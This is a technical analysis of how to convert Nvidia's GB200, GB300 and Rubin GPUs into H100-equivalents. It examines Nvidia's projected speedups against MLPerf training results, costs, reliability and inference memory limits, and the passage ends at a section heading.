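New chips usually start with lower utilization because engineers have had years to tune the software for the old ones. A GPU in a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s by peak BF16 speed. If it ran at 34% utilization, as H100s did on GPT-3 in January 2024, while H100s ran at 54%, it would do the work of only 1.6 H100s. It would do the work of 2.5 once better software raised its utilization to 54% too. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run on GB200 racks, which still had immature software and frequent faults, but they expected considerable improvement by the end of that year.

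Software for older chips keeps improving too. He and colleagues had AI coding agents write a separate training program for each of seven combinations of model and chip. On H100s, these programs raised MFU by 5% to 9% over Megatron-LM for the dense models and by 18% for the mixture-of-experts model. If such methods spread, an H100 will do more training per hour in 2026 than it did in 2024, but will still count as one H100-equivalent.

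The choice of software can matter more than the chip generation. Ding and colleagues tuned two widely used training programs for the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same cluster of A100s, and one was 3.4 times as fast as the other. The job was small and used short texts, and the gap may be narrower for large runs, which developers tune more carefully.

MFU is also a poor way to compare chips when the models differ. Beam's 21% on GB300s is far below the 54% that Llama 3 405B reached on H100s, but Beam is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama is dense. The mixture-of-experts model that He and colleagues trained on H100s started at 23.5%, close to Beam's figure. Newer chips can also do much better than 21% with this kind of model. Tao and colleagues reached 42% to 44% in BF16 in a small test on eight B300s, though the test involved none of the long-distance communication that a run on thousands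 of GPUs needs.

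## Nvidia's performance claims for GB200 and its successors

When Nvidia launched the GB200 NVL72 in March 2024, it claimed that the rack's GPUs would run large language models up to 30 times as fast as the same number of H100s and train them 4 times as fast. People still quote these figures as if they were conversion ratios. The 30x figure appears in the launch announcement (Nvidia, 2024), and an Nvidia technical blog post gives both figures for GPT-MoE-1.8T, a mixture-of-experts test model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Patel and Nishball (2024) treat this model as OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*.

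Each GPU in a GB200 has only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. The table lists the conditions behind each claim, most of them from footnotes.

| | Training, 4x | Inference, 30x |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell system | 456 GB200 racks (32,832 GPUs) | One GB200 rack (72 GPUs) |
| H100 system | 4,096 eight-GPU servers (32,768 GPUs) | Nine eight-GPU servers (72 GPUs) |
| Number format | FP8 on the GB200, not stated for the H100 | FP4 on the GB200, FP8 on the older chips according to Patel and Nishball |
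| Response-speed limit | None | First token within 5 seconds, then one every 50 milliseconds |
| Length of text | Not stated | 32,768 tokens in, 1,024 out |
| Basis | Projected | Projected |

Blackwell products were not due until later in 2024, so Nvidia could only project these figures. Its October 2025 Blackwell datasheet still labels both "projected".

Nvidia's blog post is careless with some hardware counts. It refers to "32k GB200 NVL72", which would be 32,000 racks with 2.3 million GPUs, but Nvidia meant 32,000 GPUs. It also lists the rack in the inference comparison as having 18 superchips, although a full rack has 36, in 18 trays.

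### The training claim

The two clusters have almost the same number of GPUs, so the 4x is a ratio per GPU. If both train in FP8, it splits into two parts:

$$4 \approx 2.5\ \text{(peak speed)} \times 1.6\ \text{(higher utilization)}$$

If the H100s reached 25% of their peak, the GB200s would have to reach 40%. That seems possible, since mixture-of-experts models often train at low utilization on H100s. If the H100s reached 40%, the GB200s would need 63%, well above anything SemiAnalysis measured in FP8 on H100s.

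Nvidia credits FP8 for the speedup, which is odd because the H100 also supports FP8. If Nvidia assumed that the H100s trained in BF16, the difference in peak speed alone would give a 5x speedup, and the GB200s could reach 4x even with lower utilization than the H100s.

### The inference claim

Nvidia's datasheet lists 116 output tokens per second for each GPU in the GB200 rack and 3.5 for each H100, a ratio of 33 that Nvidia rounds to 30. If each user receives a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second, the rack's 72 GPUs could serve about 420 users at once, while 72 H100s could serve only about 13. The test conditions clearly suit the H100 very badly.

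Patel and Nishball used their own simulator to work out why. When they gave both systems the same number format, the advantage fell from 30x to about 18x. Their baseline was the H200, while Nvidia's footnotes name the H100, so the breakdown is approximate:

$$30 \approx 2.5\ \text{(peak speed)} \times 1.7\ \text{(FP4 against FP8)} \times 7\ \text{(links, memory and test conditions)}$$

Much of the factor of 7 comes from the size of the model. At 8 bits per parameter it takes up 1.8 terabytes, so it needs at least 23 H100s, or three servers. To answer each user quickly, the operator uses tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across many GPUs so that they can read the parameters from memory in parallel. The GPUs then have to exchange results several times per layer, over NVLink inside a server but over a much slower network between servers. In Patel and Nishball's simulation, extending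 the split beyond eight H200s raised the speed per user only from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second and cut total throughput per GPU by about 23%. Throughput dropped again beyond 16 GPUs and beyond 32. The baseline on Nvidia's launch slide used a 64-way split, which Patel and Nishball call "the worst possible parallelism scheme" for the H200.

The 5-second limit widens the gap. A system must process all 32,768 input tokens before it starts its answer, and that step depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Operators normally get high throughput by handling many requests in one batch, but a large batch on a slower chip would miss the deadline. In Patel and Nishball's simulation with 512 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens and the same response limits, the advantage was less than 8x.

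They still thought Nvidia's scenario was realistic, apart from the mismatch in number formats, and suggested that AI agents might need even longer inputs relative to their outputs. Agents have since become a major use of AI, so the long input looks less contrived than it did in 2024.

Nvidia's claim that the rack uses up to 25 times less energy compares one GB200 rack with 65 racks of H100 servers that have the same throughput in this scenario, so it is not separate evidence. Nvidia's GB200 page now also advertises "10x greater performance" for mixture-of-experts models, without naming a baseline. The 30x figure also comes from a mixture-of-experts model.

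### Why the 30x does not apply to training

In pretraining, no user is waiting for an answer, so the developer can use large batches and split the model in whichever way wastes the least time. This removes the conditions that slowed the H100 most in Nvidia's inference comparison. For training the same model, Nvidia projects a 4x gain over the H100.

By peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 GPUs in GB200 racks are equivalent to 253,000 H100s. Using Nvidia's training projection, they would be equivalent to 400,000 H100s. Multiplying by 30 would give 3 million, about 12 times the figure based on peak speed.

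The 30x speedup can also exceed what the hardware can do. An H100 training in FP8 at 40% of its peak does about 790 teraFLOP/s. Thirty times that is 23,700 teraFLOP/s, more than twice the GB200's dense FP4 peak of 10,000 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

Even the 4x is a poor conversion ratio, because it includes an assumed gain in utilization. An analyst who multiplies by 4 and then assumes that GB200s run closer to their peak would count the same gain twice.

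### Nvidia's case for comparing racks

Nvidia treats the whole data center as "the unit of compute" in its description of the Vera Rubin platform. It argues that the speed of a chip on its own is the wrong thing to measure, because peak speed alone doesn't limit modern workloads. For example, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually sit on different GPUs, and the next layer can't start until their results come back. If the links between the GPUs are slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle.

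The GB200 rack enlarges the scale-up domain, the group of GPUs that share the fastest links, from eight GPUs in an H100 server to 72. In its documentation, Nvidia attributes the 4x and the 30x to this larger and faster domain, and describes NVLink as 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet. That ratio divides NVLink's combined speed in both directions by Ethernet's speed in one. When both are measured in one direction, NVLink is 18 times as fast, at 900 gigabytes per second against 50.

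Nvidia also published projections for an eight-GPU B200 server, which make it possible to estimate how much the rack itself adds.

| Per GPU | H100 server | B200 server | GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the scale-up domain | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Peak FP8 speed, relative to H100 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Projected training speed, relative to H100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Projected output, tokens per second | 3.5 | 58 | 116 |

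In training, the rack is a third faster per GPU than the B200 server. Its GPUs have an 11% higher peak speed, which leaves a gain of about 20% from the larger domain. In inference, the rack is twice as fast, which leaves a gain of about 80%. The 20% is rough because Nvidia rounds the training figures to whole numbers, but the larger domain seems to matter much more for fast inference than for training.

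The B200 server already has a 15x advantage over the H100 in Nvidia's inference chart, with no more GPUs in its domain. The likely reason is memory. The server has 1.4 terabytes, so the test model doesn't fit at 8 bits per parameter but does at 4 bits. Nvidia probably assumed FP4 here, which would let a single server hold the whole model and avoid the slow network altogether. (Patel and Nishball say the launch slide had the B200 in FP8, so that comparison must have used more than one server.)

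Nvidia's argument is good but incomplete. The size of a rack's advantage depends on the model and how the operator runs it, so no single multiple applies to every job.

### From speed per chip to output per megawatt

A year after the launch, Nvidia had begun to compare whole data centers with the same power supply. In the slides for its March 2025 conference, Nvidia (2025) claimed that a 100-megawatt site with GB200 racks would have 40 times the output of one with H100s when running the model DeepSeek-R1. The Blackwell chips again used FP4 and the Hopper chips FP8.

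The slide assumes that 100 megawatts can power 45,000 H100s or 85,000 Blackwell dies (42,500 GPUs). If the site draws twice its chips' rated power, the Blackwell number is about right, but the site could power about 71,000 H100s. With that many H100s, each producing the same output as the slide assumes, Blackwell's 40x advantage would shrink to about 25x.

On its GB300 product page, Nvidia claims a 50x increase in "AI factory output" over Hopper. This too is a projection for DeepSeek-R1. It compares FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the H100, and the two systems schedule requests differently. Nvidia gets the 50 by multiplying a 10x gain in tokens per second per user by a 5x gain in tokens per second per megawatt. A data center with those gains would produce 5 times as many tokens from the same power. Each user would also get an answer 10 times as fast, which is valuable, but multiplying the two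 gains doesn't give a quantity of output.

Nvidia uses throughput per megawatt because many operators can get more chips but not more electricity, so this ratio determines how much they can sell. In a July 2026 post, Nvidia calls it the metric that determines whether AI infrastructure "can profitably scale". Nvidia also emphasizes cost per token, which determines the profit on each sale.

Throughput per megawatt and cost per token are useful to a buyer but harder to convert into computing power. Throughput per megawatt depends on cooling and power management as well as the chip, and Nvidia says its MaxLPS software can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Cost per token also depends on prices, which Nvidia doesn't give in its footnotes.

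### Vera Rubin

For training, Nvidia still compares numbers of GPUs. In a chart on its Vera Rubin page, it projects that Vera Rubin racks will need one-fourth as many GPUs as GB200 racks to train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in a month. The same chart in the June 2026 datasheet is headed "1/4 Fewer GPUs", which literally means a reduction of only a quarter.

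This claim is easier to explain than the one for the GB200. Rubin's dense peak is 3.5 times the GB200's in both FP8 and FP4, so utilization has to rise by only about 14% to reach 4x. Nvidia doesn't state the number format, but the claim clearly depends on a low-precision one, because Rubin's BF16 peak is only 1.6 times the GB200's and utilization would have to be 2.5 times as high. Nvidia makes the same 4x claim for the eight-GPU Rubin server against the B200 server. The Rubin server's FP4 peak is 3.9 times the B200 server's, which accounts for nearly all of the claimed gain.

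For inference, Nvidia claims up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, and a tenth of the cost per token, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Later measurements support a gain of this size. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave measured a 10x gain on DeepSeek-R1 after months of engineering work with Nvidia. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain of more than 10x per watt over the previous generation in an industry benchmark.

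In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a much larger gain of up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, along with up to 35 times lower cost per token. Unlike the 30x figure from 2024, this result was measured. Nvidia ran the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis workload that replays recorded sessions of an AI coding agent. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

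Nvidia adds in a technical post that the 30x applies at 160 tokens per second for each user, eight times the speed in the 2024 comparison. The gains in Rubin's specifications are far too small to explain the 30x. Compared with the GB300, each Rubin GPU has 2.3 times the dense FP4 speed, or 3.3 times with Rubin's adaptive compression, and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Both racks connect 72 GPUs, so the size of the scale-up domain can't explain the rest.

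The response speed chosen for the comparison probably explains much of the claimed 30x advantage. Any system produces fewer total tokens as the speed for each user rises, and its output drops sharply near its limit. A 3x advantage becomes 30x at a speed where the older rack has lost 90% of its throughput and the newer one has lost none. Nvidia also claims 10x over the GB200 but 30x over the faster GB300, which supports this explanation.

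Readers can't safely multiply these ratios together. In the same post, Nvidia puts the GB300 at up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Multiplying that by Rubin's 30x advantage over the GB300 would make Rubin 450 times as good as the H200, but the result would be valid only if both ratios applied at the same response speed. The GB300's advantage over the H200 also varies by model, and is about 80x on the larger Kimi K3.

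AgentX is also very unlike training. According to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), systems can reuse stored results for more than 95% of the context in AgentX sessions instead of processing the text again. Pretraining does not reuse results this way because the weights keep changing.

Rubin's measured gain in training is far smaller. Nvidia (2026) reports that Rubin is up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, in the MLPerf training benchmark. The GB300's peak FP4 throughput is 1.5 times the GB200's. Even if it trained faster by that full ratio, Rubin would be at most 3 times as fast as the GB200. However, the projected 4x is for a much larger model, and Nvidia's software for Rubin is still new.

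## Measured training speed of GB200 against H100

In June 2025, GPUs in GB200 racks trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. Based on their specifications, they should have been 2.5 times as fast. The result comes from MLPerf Training, a public benchmark of training speed. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the benchmark and publishes new results about every six months.

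### How MLPerf Training works

An MLPerf Training result is the time, in minutes, that a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a given quality. In the Llama 3.1 405B test, the target is a log perplexity of 5.6, where log perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen. The time depends on the whole system, including the memory, network and software, and on how well the model learns in the chosen number format. If rounding errors slow learning, the model needs more data to reach the target, which offsets some of the speed gained from shorter numbers.

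Training times vary from run to run because training involves chance. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, submitters repeat each test, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. The Llama test is expensive, so submitters run it only three times and report the middle result. Even after this, results on the language tests vary by roughly 5% either way.

Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own systems, and the results then go through peer review. MLCommons (2025) counted 201 results from 20 organizations in version 5.0, the June 2025 round.

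Most comparisons between chips use the closed division, in which everyone trains the same model. For the Llama test, MLCommons also fixes most of the training settings and supplies formulas for a few others. The open division allows changes to the model and the training method. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) describes how the server maker HPE used the open division to test different settings for Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack. HPE cut the training time from 475 minutes to 158 by shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the size of the weight changes gradually increases. Using smaller batches as well cut the time to 50 minutes. That gain, on the same hardware, is bigger than any new chip generation has brought in MLPerf.

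Unusually, the Llama test starts from Meta's finished model. MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* explains that a task force chose this model after first trying one it had trained on 32 billion tokens, which gave results that varied too much. Meta's model had little left to learn from the test data, so the task force replaced its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The model has to adapt to the new tokens, and the clock stops once it predicts them well enough.

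### The first GB200 results

Nvidia compares two closed-division entries from the June 2025 round, each with 512 GPUs. The Hopper system took 269.12 minutes and the GB200 system 121.09. Nvidia labels the older chips only "Hopper", but the H100 and H200 have the same peak speed on paper, and the GB200's is 2.5 times as high.

Nvidia also reports that the GB200 reached up to 1,960 teraFLOP/s per GPU in this test. That is 78% of the BF16 peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s, or 39% of the FP8 peak of 5,000. An efficiency of 78% would be hard to believe, since an H100 slows down too much under heavy load to exceed about 74% of its peak. Nvidia almost certainly did most of the arithmetic in FP8, so 39% is the more meaningful figure.

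If the 1,960 applies to the 512-GPU run, the Hopper GPUs averaged about 880 teraFLOP/s, or 45% of their FP8 peak. Patel and Nishball measured about 43% for the same model on H100s, so the estimate looks reasonable. The difference in utilization accounts for the gap between the paper ratio and the measured one:

$$2.5 \times \frac{39\%}{45\%} \approx 2.2$$

The GB200 system's utilization was lower even though the rack's larger scale-up domain should help with a model of this size. In its largest GB200 run, with 2,496 GPUs, Nvidia split each copy of the model across 64 GPUs in one rack. The GPUs therefore exchanged all intermediate results over NVLink, and only the combined weight changes passed between racks.

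Nvidia left the other eight GPUs in each rack out of the job so that a single fault would be less likely to disable the whole rack. The 2,496 GPUs used therefore came from 39 racks containing 2,808. For an owner who does the same and has no other work for the spare GPUs, the ratio per GPU bought is about 2.0.

The speedup on other tests in the round ranged from 2.2 to 2.6.

| Test | GPUs | Hopper, minutes | GB200, minutes | Ratio |
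|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | 512 | 269.12 | 121.09 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 8 | 27.93 | 11.14 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion v2, image generation | 8 | 33.97 | 12.86 | 2.6 |
| R-GAT, graph neural network | 8 | 11.18 | 4.97 | 2.2 |

The last three rows slightly overstate the GB200's advantage, because the Hopper times are H100 results from the previous round. MLCommons compared the eight-processor results of the two rounds and found smaller speedups of 2.10 times for the fine-tuning test and 2.28 times for Stable Diffusion, probably because the older round also included H200s. Nvidia later timed the fine-tuning test on updated software at 21.84 minutes on eight H200s and 10.34 minutes on eight GB200s, a ratio of 2.1. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so some of the GB200's advantage over the H100 in this test seems to come from memory.

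### FP4 and the GB300

In the November 2025 round, version 5.1, Nvidia submitted the first MLPerf training results to use FP4. It ran the last few training steps in FP8 to recover accuracy. GB300 racks first appeared in the same round, and Nvidia reports that their GPUs trained Llama 3.1 405B more than 4 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs.

The 4x combines a new chip with a new number format and a few months of software work. Other results from the round make it possible to separate some of these. A cluster of 5,120 GB200 GPUs finished the test in 10 minutes, and Nvidia says that going from 512 GPUs to 5,120 was 85% efficient, meaning that ten times as many GPUs trained 8.5 times as fast. On that basis, 512 GB200 GPUs would have needed about 85 minutes, compared with 121 in June. The same hardware had become 1.4 times as fast, and the GB300 was faster again by about 1.3:

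$$4 \approx 2.2\ \text{(GB200 against Hopper)} \times 1.4\ \text{(FP4 and software)} \times 1.3\ \text{(GB300 against GB200)}$$

Nvidia gives no separate figures for FP4 and software. Even if FP4 accounted for the whole factor of 1.4, the gain would be well short of the doubling in peak speed. The Hopper time in this comparison also came from an earlier round, so the new chips used newer software. That probably inflates the 4x figure only slightly, because Hopper software was already mature and improving slowly.

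The effect of cluster size is easier to separate. Nvidia advertised the 10-minute result as 2.7 times faster than the best Blackwell entry of the previous round. Most of that speedup came from using 2.05 times as many GPUs. At a similar cluster size, each GPU was 1.42 times as fast as in the previous round, and the larger cluster lost about 7% in efficiency. Reading the 2.7 as an improvement in the chip or its software would overstate the gain per GPU by nearly a factor of two.

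The next round, in June 2026, allowed a closer comparison of the two Blackwell racks. In its statement to MLCommons, Nvidia says the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. That is more than the difference in their peak speeds, since the GB300's peak is 1.5 times the GB200's in FP4 and the same in FP8. Nvidia credits the GB300's larger memory and power budget. With more memory, a developer can avoid recomputing intermediate results and split the model across fewer GPUs, which reduces communication. More power presumably lets the chip keep a higher clock speed. Some of the entries Nvidia compared are from the November round, so newer software may also have helped.

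Power draw can matter just as much between two systems of the older generation. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, found that the fine-tuning test took 30–35% longer on GH200s, which join a Hopper GPU to a CPU, than on the same number of H200s. The GH200s drew about 510 watts during training and the H200s about 700, which KRAI thinks largely explains the gap.

### DeepSeek-V3 and very large clusters

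The June 2026 round, version 6.0, added two mixture-of-experts models. The larger, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (MLCommons, 2026). It is closer to current practice than Llama 3.1 405B, since major developers have largely switched to mixture-of-experts designs.

The cloud company CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-V3 test on three sizes of GB300 cluster.

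| GPUs | Minutes | Speedup from doubling the GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | – | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 | 276 |

Four times as many GPUs trained only 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear scaling". The largest cluster used 46% more GPU time than the smallest for the same result. These losses are partly due to the benchmark, because the job is so small for a cluster of that size that each GPU has little work to do between exchanges with the others. Submitters could give each GPU more work by using larger batches, but the model would then usually need more data to reach the target. In a real pretraining run of several weeks, a developer can use larger batches and would probably lose less.

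Smaller clusters scale better. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* cites Nvidia figures of 97% to 98.5% scaling efficiency from 256 to 1,024 GPUs in GB300 racks, depending on the training software. Scaling also depends on the network. Cisco reported 76–80% each time it doubled the number of GPUs in its Ethernet clusters for language-model pretraining.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Microsoft's Azure cloud had the fastest time, 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200 GPUs. CoreWeave's 4,096 GB300 GPUs took 9.77 minutes, slightly less than the 5,120 GB200 GPUs had needed seven months earlier. Because these runs used different numbers of GPUs, a fair comparison multiplies the minutes by the number of GPUs. Azure's record took 965 GPU-hours, while CoreWeave's slower run took 667.

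### Software gains in 2026

A new system can get faster without any change to the hardware. In Nvidia's own tests, the training speed for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s rose 27% in three months of 2026, from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The later figure is a third of the chip's FP8 peak.

Nvidia lists several changes it made for the June round:

- It moved control of each training step from the general-purpose processor to the GPU. Previously the GPU had to stop and report how many tokens each expert had received before the next operation could start. Together with merging small operations into larger ones, the change sped up DeepSeek-V3 by over 8% and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B by 93%.
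- Better overlap between computing and exchanging tokens among experts gave 8%.
- Faster code for choosing experts and moving tokens to them gave 5%.
- Spreading the layers more evenly across GPUs reduced waiting and gave 4%.

The four gains for DeepSeek-V3 compound to about 27%, the same as the rise Nvidia measured over three months. The match may be partly coincidence, because Nvidia also switched attention to an 8-bit format and did not report how much that helped.

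The 93% gain for GPT-OSS shows how poorly a small mixture-of-experts model can run on a fast chip. Each operation finishes so quickly that the overhead of starting the next one takes up much of the time. Operations take longer on an H100, so overhead takes up a smaller share of the time. Software that reduces this overhead can therefore speed up both chips and raise the measured speed ratio of a new chip to an H100.

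Digital Citizen also reports a fourfold improvement in the GB200's efficiency. The MLPerf results for Llama 3.1 405B improved far less, by a factor of 1.4 per GPU between the first two rounds. A fourfold gain is plausible if it started from early software that ran a mixture-of-experts model badly, but multiplying the 2.2 ratio measured in June 2025 by four would be a mistake.

### Cost and reliability

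In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 GPU costs 1.6 times as much as an H100 to own and operate, so it has to train at least 1.6 times as fast to be the better buy. They put the cost of an eight-GPU H100 server for a large cloud company at $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other items. A GB200 rack cost $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with those items. The totals come to about $31,000 per H100 and $54,000 per GB200 GPU. The 1.6 ratio also includes running costs such as electricity.

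The MLPerf ratio of 2.2 exceeds that threshold, giving nearly 40% more training per dollar. But the benchmark leaves out most of the effect of breakdowns, and the early GB200 racks broke down often. Patel and Nishball singled out the copper backplane that carries the NVLink connections between the GPUs. It remained unreliable even after extensive testing, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults in it were poor. Each fault can also affect more GPUs, since up to 72 depend on the same set of links, compared with eight in an H100 server.

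A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Reflection's Beam run, on GB300 racks, spent 77% of its time on steps that contributed to the final model. Meta seems to have lost only about 7% of its GPU-hours to pauses and repeated work when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. If a GB200 run lost as much time as Beam did and used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, its advantage per GPU bought would be

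$$2.2 \times \frac{0.77}{0.93} \times \frac{64}{72} \approx 1.6$$

At that ratio the GB200 would only break even. With the 92% that Beam reached in the last fifth of its training steps, the advantage would be 1.9 and the GB200 would clearly be cheaper. Beam is only one company's run, and some of its lost time may have been unrelated to the racks. Still, the example suggests that reliability could decide whether an early buyer gained anything.

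In August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no very large training run on GB200 racks, but developers have since completed long runs on Blackwell chips. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GB300 GPUs, and Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in FP4, a number format that Hopper chips cannot compute in. Both models are large, but training them took about $3\times10^{24}$ and $7\times10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the $3.8\times10^{25}$ used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. These runs are good evidence that Blackwell systems can work for weeks at a time, but weaker evidence about runs ten or a hundred times larger.

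### What short runs leave out

At the GB200's reported speed, the Llama test on 512 GPUs takes at most

$$512 \times 7{,}265\ \text{seconds} \times 1.96\times10^{15} \approx 7.3\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about one five-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train the model, and it covers fewer than 3 billion tokens. Some problems take much longer to appear. For example, one FP4 model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. An FP4 recipe can therefore pass the MLPerf accuracy test and still fail in a full training run.

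Hardware faults are also rare in such short tests. Beam restarted about once for every 31,000 GPU-hours. The GB200 entry on 512 GPUs took 1,033 GPU-hours, so at Beam's rate it would have had about a 3% chance of a restart. The 8,192-GPU Llama run would have had about the same chance.

The software is also unusually good. Nvidia's engineers spend months tuning a handful of benchmark models and publish the code, which its partners often start from. A lab with a new model design has to do its own tuning, and much of its computing goes to experiments that nobody tunes. Even at Nvidia, one research group's jobs averaged an MFU of only 25% on H100s. Less efficient code can affect the ratio between two chips less than it affects their speeds. If a lab's code is half as efficient as Nvidia's on both chips, the ratio stays at 2.2. But labs have had years to adapt their code to the H100, so at first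 their code will probably fall further short of Nvidia's on a new system.

Vendors also choose which results to submit and which to compare. Nvidia notes that performance per GPU is not an official MLPerf metric. The company calculates the ratios itself, sometimes from entries in different rounds.

### How measured ratios differ from paper ratios

The latest round, version 6.1 in November 2026, included the first results for Rubin. Nvidia reports that Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, about half the 8.03 minutes that GB300s needed. The speedups on the other six tests were smaller, from 1.4 to 1.6 times. Rubin's scaling efficiency was 97% from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. The largest entries still ran on older chips. According to Koparkar, Nvidia used 10,240 GPUs in GB300 racks and Azure used 10,240 in GB200 racks.

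The table lists the measured training ratios next to the ratios of peak speed. In the row that compares the GB300 with Hopper, the FP4 column shows the GB300's FP4 speed divided by Hopper's FP8 speed.

| Comparison, per GPU | Peak 8-bit speed | Peak FP4 speed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 against Hopper (June 2025, Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.5 | Not used | 2.2 |
| GB300 against Hopper (November 2025, Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.5 | 7.6 | More than 4 |
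| GB300 against GB200 (June 2026) | 1.0 | 1.5 | Up to 1.6 |
| Rubin against GB300 (November 2026, seven tests) | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 2.0 |

Benchmarks can test the speed ratios calculated from chip specifications, even though they leave out a lot. Both systems have to train the same model to the same quality, so a faster number format helps only if the model still learns. Nvidia also has the incentive and the engineers to make its new chips look good. If it gets little more than 4x from a GB300, an analyst should not assume that ordinary developers will get the 7.6x implied by its peak FP4 speed, at least until the software improves. The same reasoning casts doubt on Nvidia's launch projection that the GB200 would train 4 times as fast as the H100. With FP4 and newer software, the GB200 was a little over 3 times as fast as Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B. This result is not conclusive, because the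 projection was for a mixture-of-experts model more than four times as large.

The 8-bit ratio used for H100-equivalents is close for the GB200, overstating the measured gain by about 14%. It is too low for the GB300 if the developer trains in FP4, and too high for Rubin. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s by its 8-bit peak, but multiplying the GB300's 4x speedup over Hopper by Rubin's 1.6x speedup over the GB300 on Llama 3.1 8B gives about 6.4. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two models and several software versions, and Rubin's software is at an early stage.

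The mismatch is worst when a company replaces one of these chips with the other. If it replaced 100,000 GB300s with 100,000 Rubin GPUs, its total would rise 3.5-fold, from 253,000 to 884,000 H100-equivalents, but based on the November 2026 results, it could train at most twice as fast.

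## Why the ratio changes for inference and reinforcement learning

Peak arithmetic speed is a reasonable guide to pretraining because the chip uses most numbers thousands of times after fetching them from memory. When a model writes text, the chip may use a number only a few times before fetching the next one. Engineers call work compute-bound if arithmetic speed limits it, and memory-bound if the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

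### Operations per byte

Each second, an H100 can do 1,979 trillion FP8 operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, so it needs to do about 590 operations per byte fetched to keep its circuits busy. Each GPU in a GB200 needs to do 625.

Take a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, and weights of one byte each. In pretraining, a chip might pass 8,192 tokens through it at once. It does two operations per weight and token, reads the weights and inputs in FP8 and writes the outputs in BF16, which takes two bytes per number:

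$$\frac{2 \times 8{,}192^3}{(1+1+2) \times 8{,}192^2} = 4{,}096\ \text{operations per byte}$$

That is about seven times what the H100 needs, so the work is compute-bound. But a model writing an answer for one user can pass only one token at a time through the layer, because each token depends on the one before. The chip still has to read all the weights:

$$\frac{2 \times 8{,}192^2}{8{,}192^2} = 2\ \text{operations per byte}$$

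At that rate an H100 runs at 0.3% of its peak. Operators improve on this by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight it reads for all of them. About 300 users would be enough for this layer. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so an expert receives one token in 32 on average, and the operator would need about 9,500 users to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy in the expert layers. The chip also has to read each user's own KV cache, a stored record of the text so far.

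Inference consists of reading the prompt, called prefill, and writing the answer, called decode. Prefill is more like pretraining because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time each stage takes on a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, with 4-bit weights. With 100 users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, prefill takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of moving data. Decode takes 918 milliseconds of moving data and at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic. Prefill therefore takes about a ninth as long as decode, even though the prompts are eight times as long as the answers.

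Inference is sometimes limited by arithmetic rather than memory. During decode, operators can use the idle arithmetic circuits to start processing the next users' prompts. Epoch AI calculates that, with this overlap, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack, or at 130 if the prompts have 25,000 tokens.

Epoch AI then fitted its model to 111 measured runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The memory figure is low partly because it also reflects the time GPUs spend exchanging data with each other.

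A GPU in a GB200 has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, so the ratio between the two GPUs would be almost the same for a purely memory-bound job as for a compute-bound one. Measured ratios for inference are far higher, so memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain them.

### DeepSeek-R1 on InferenceX

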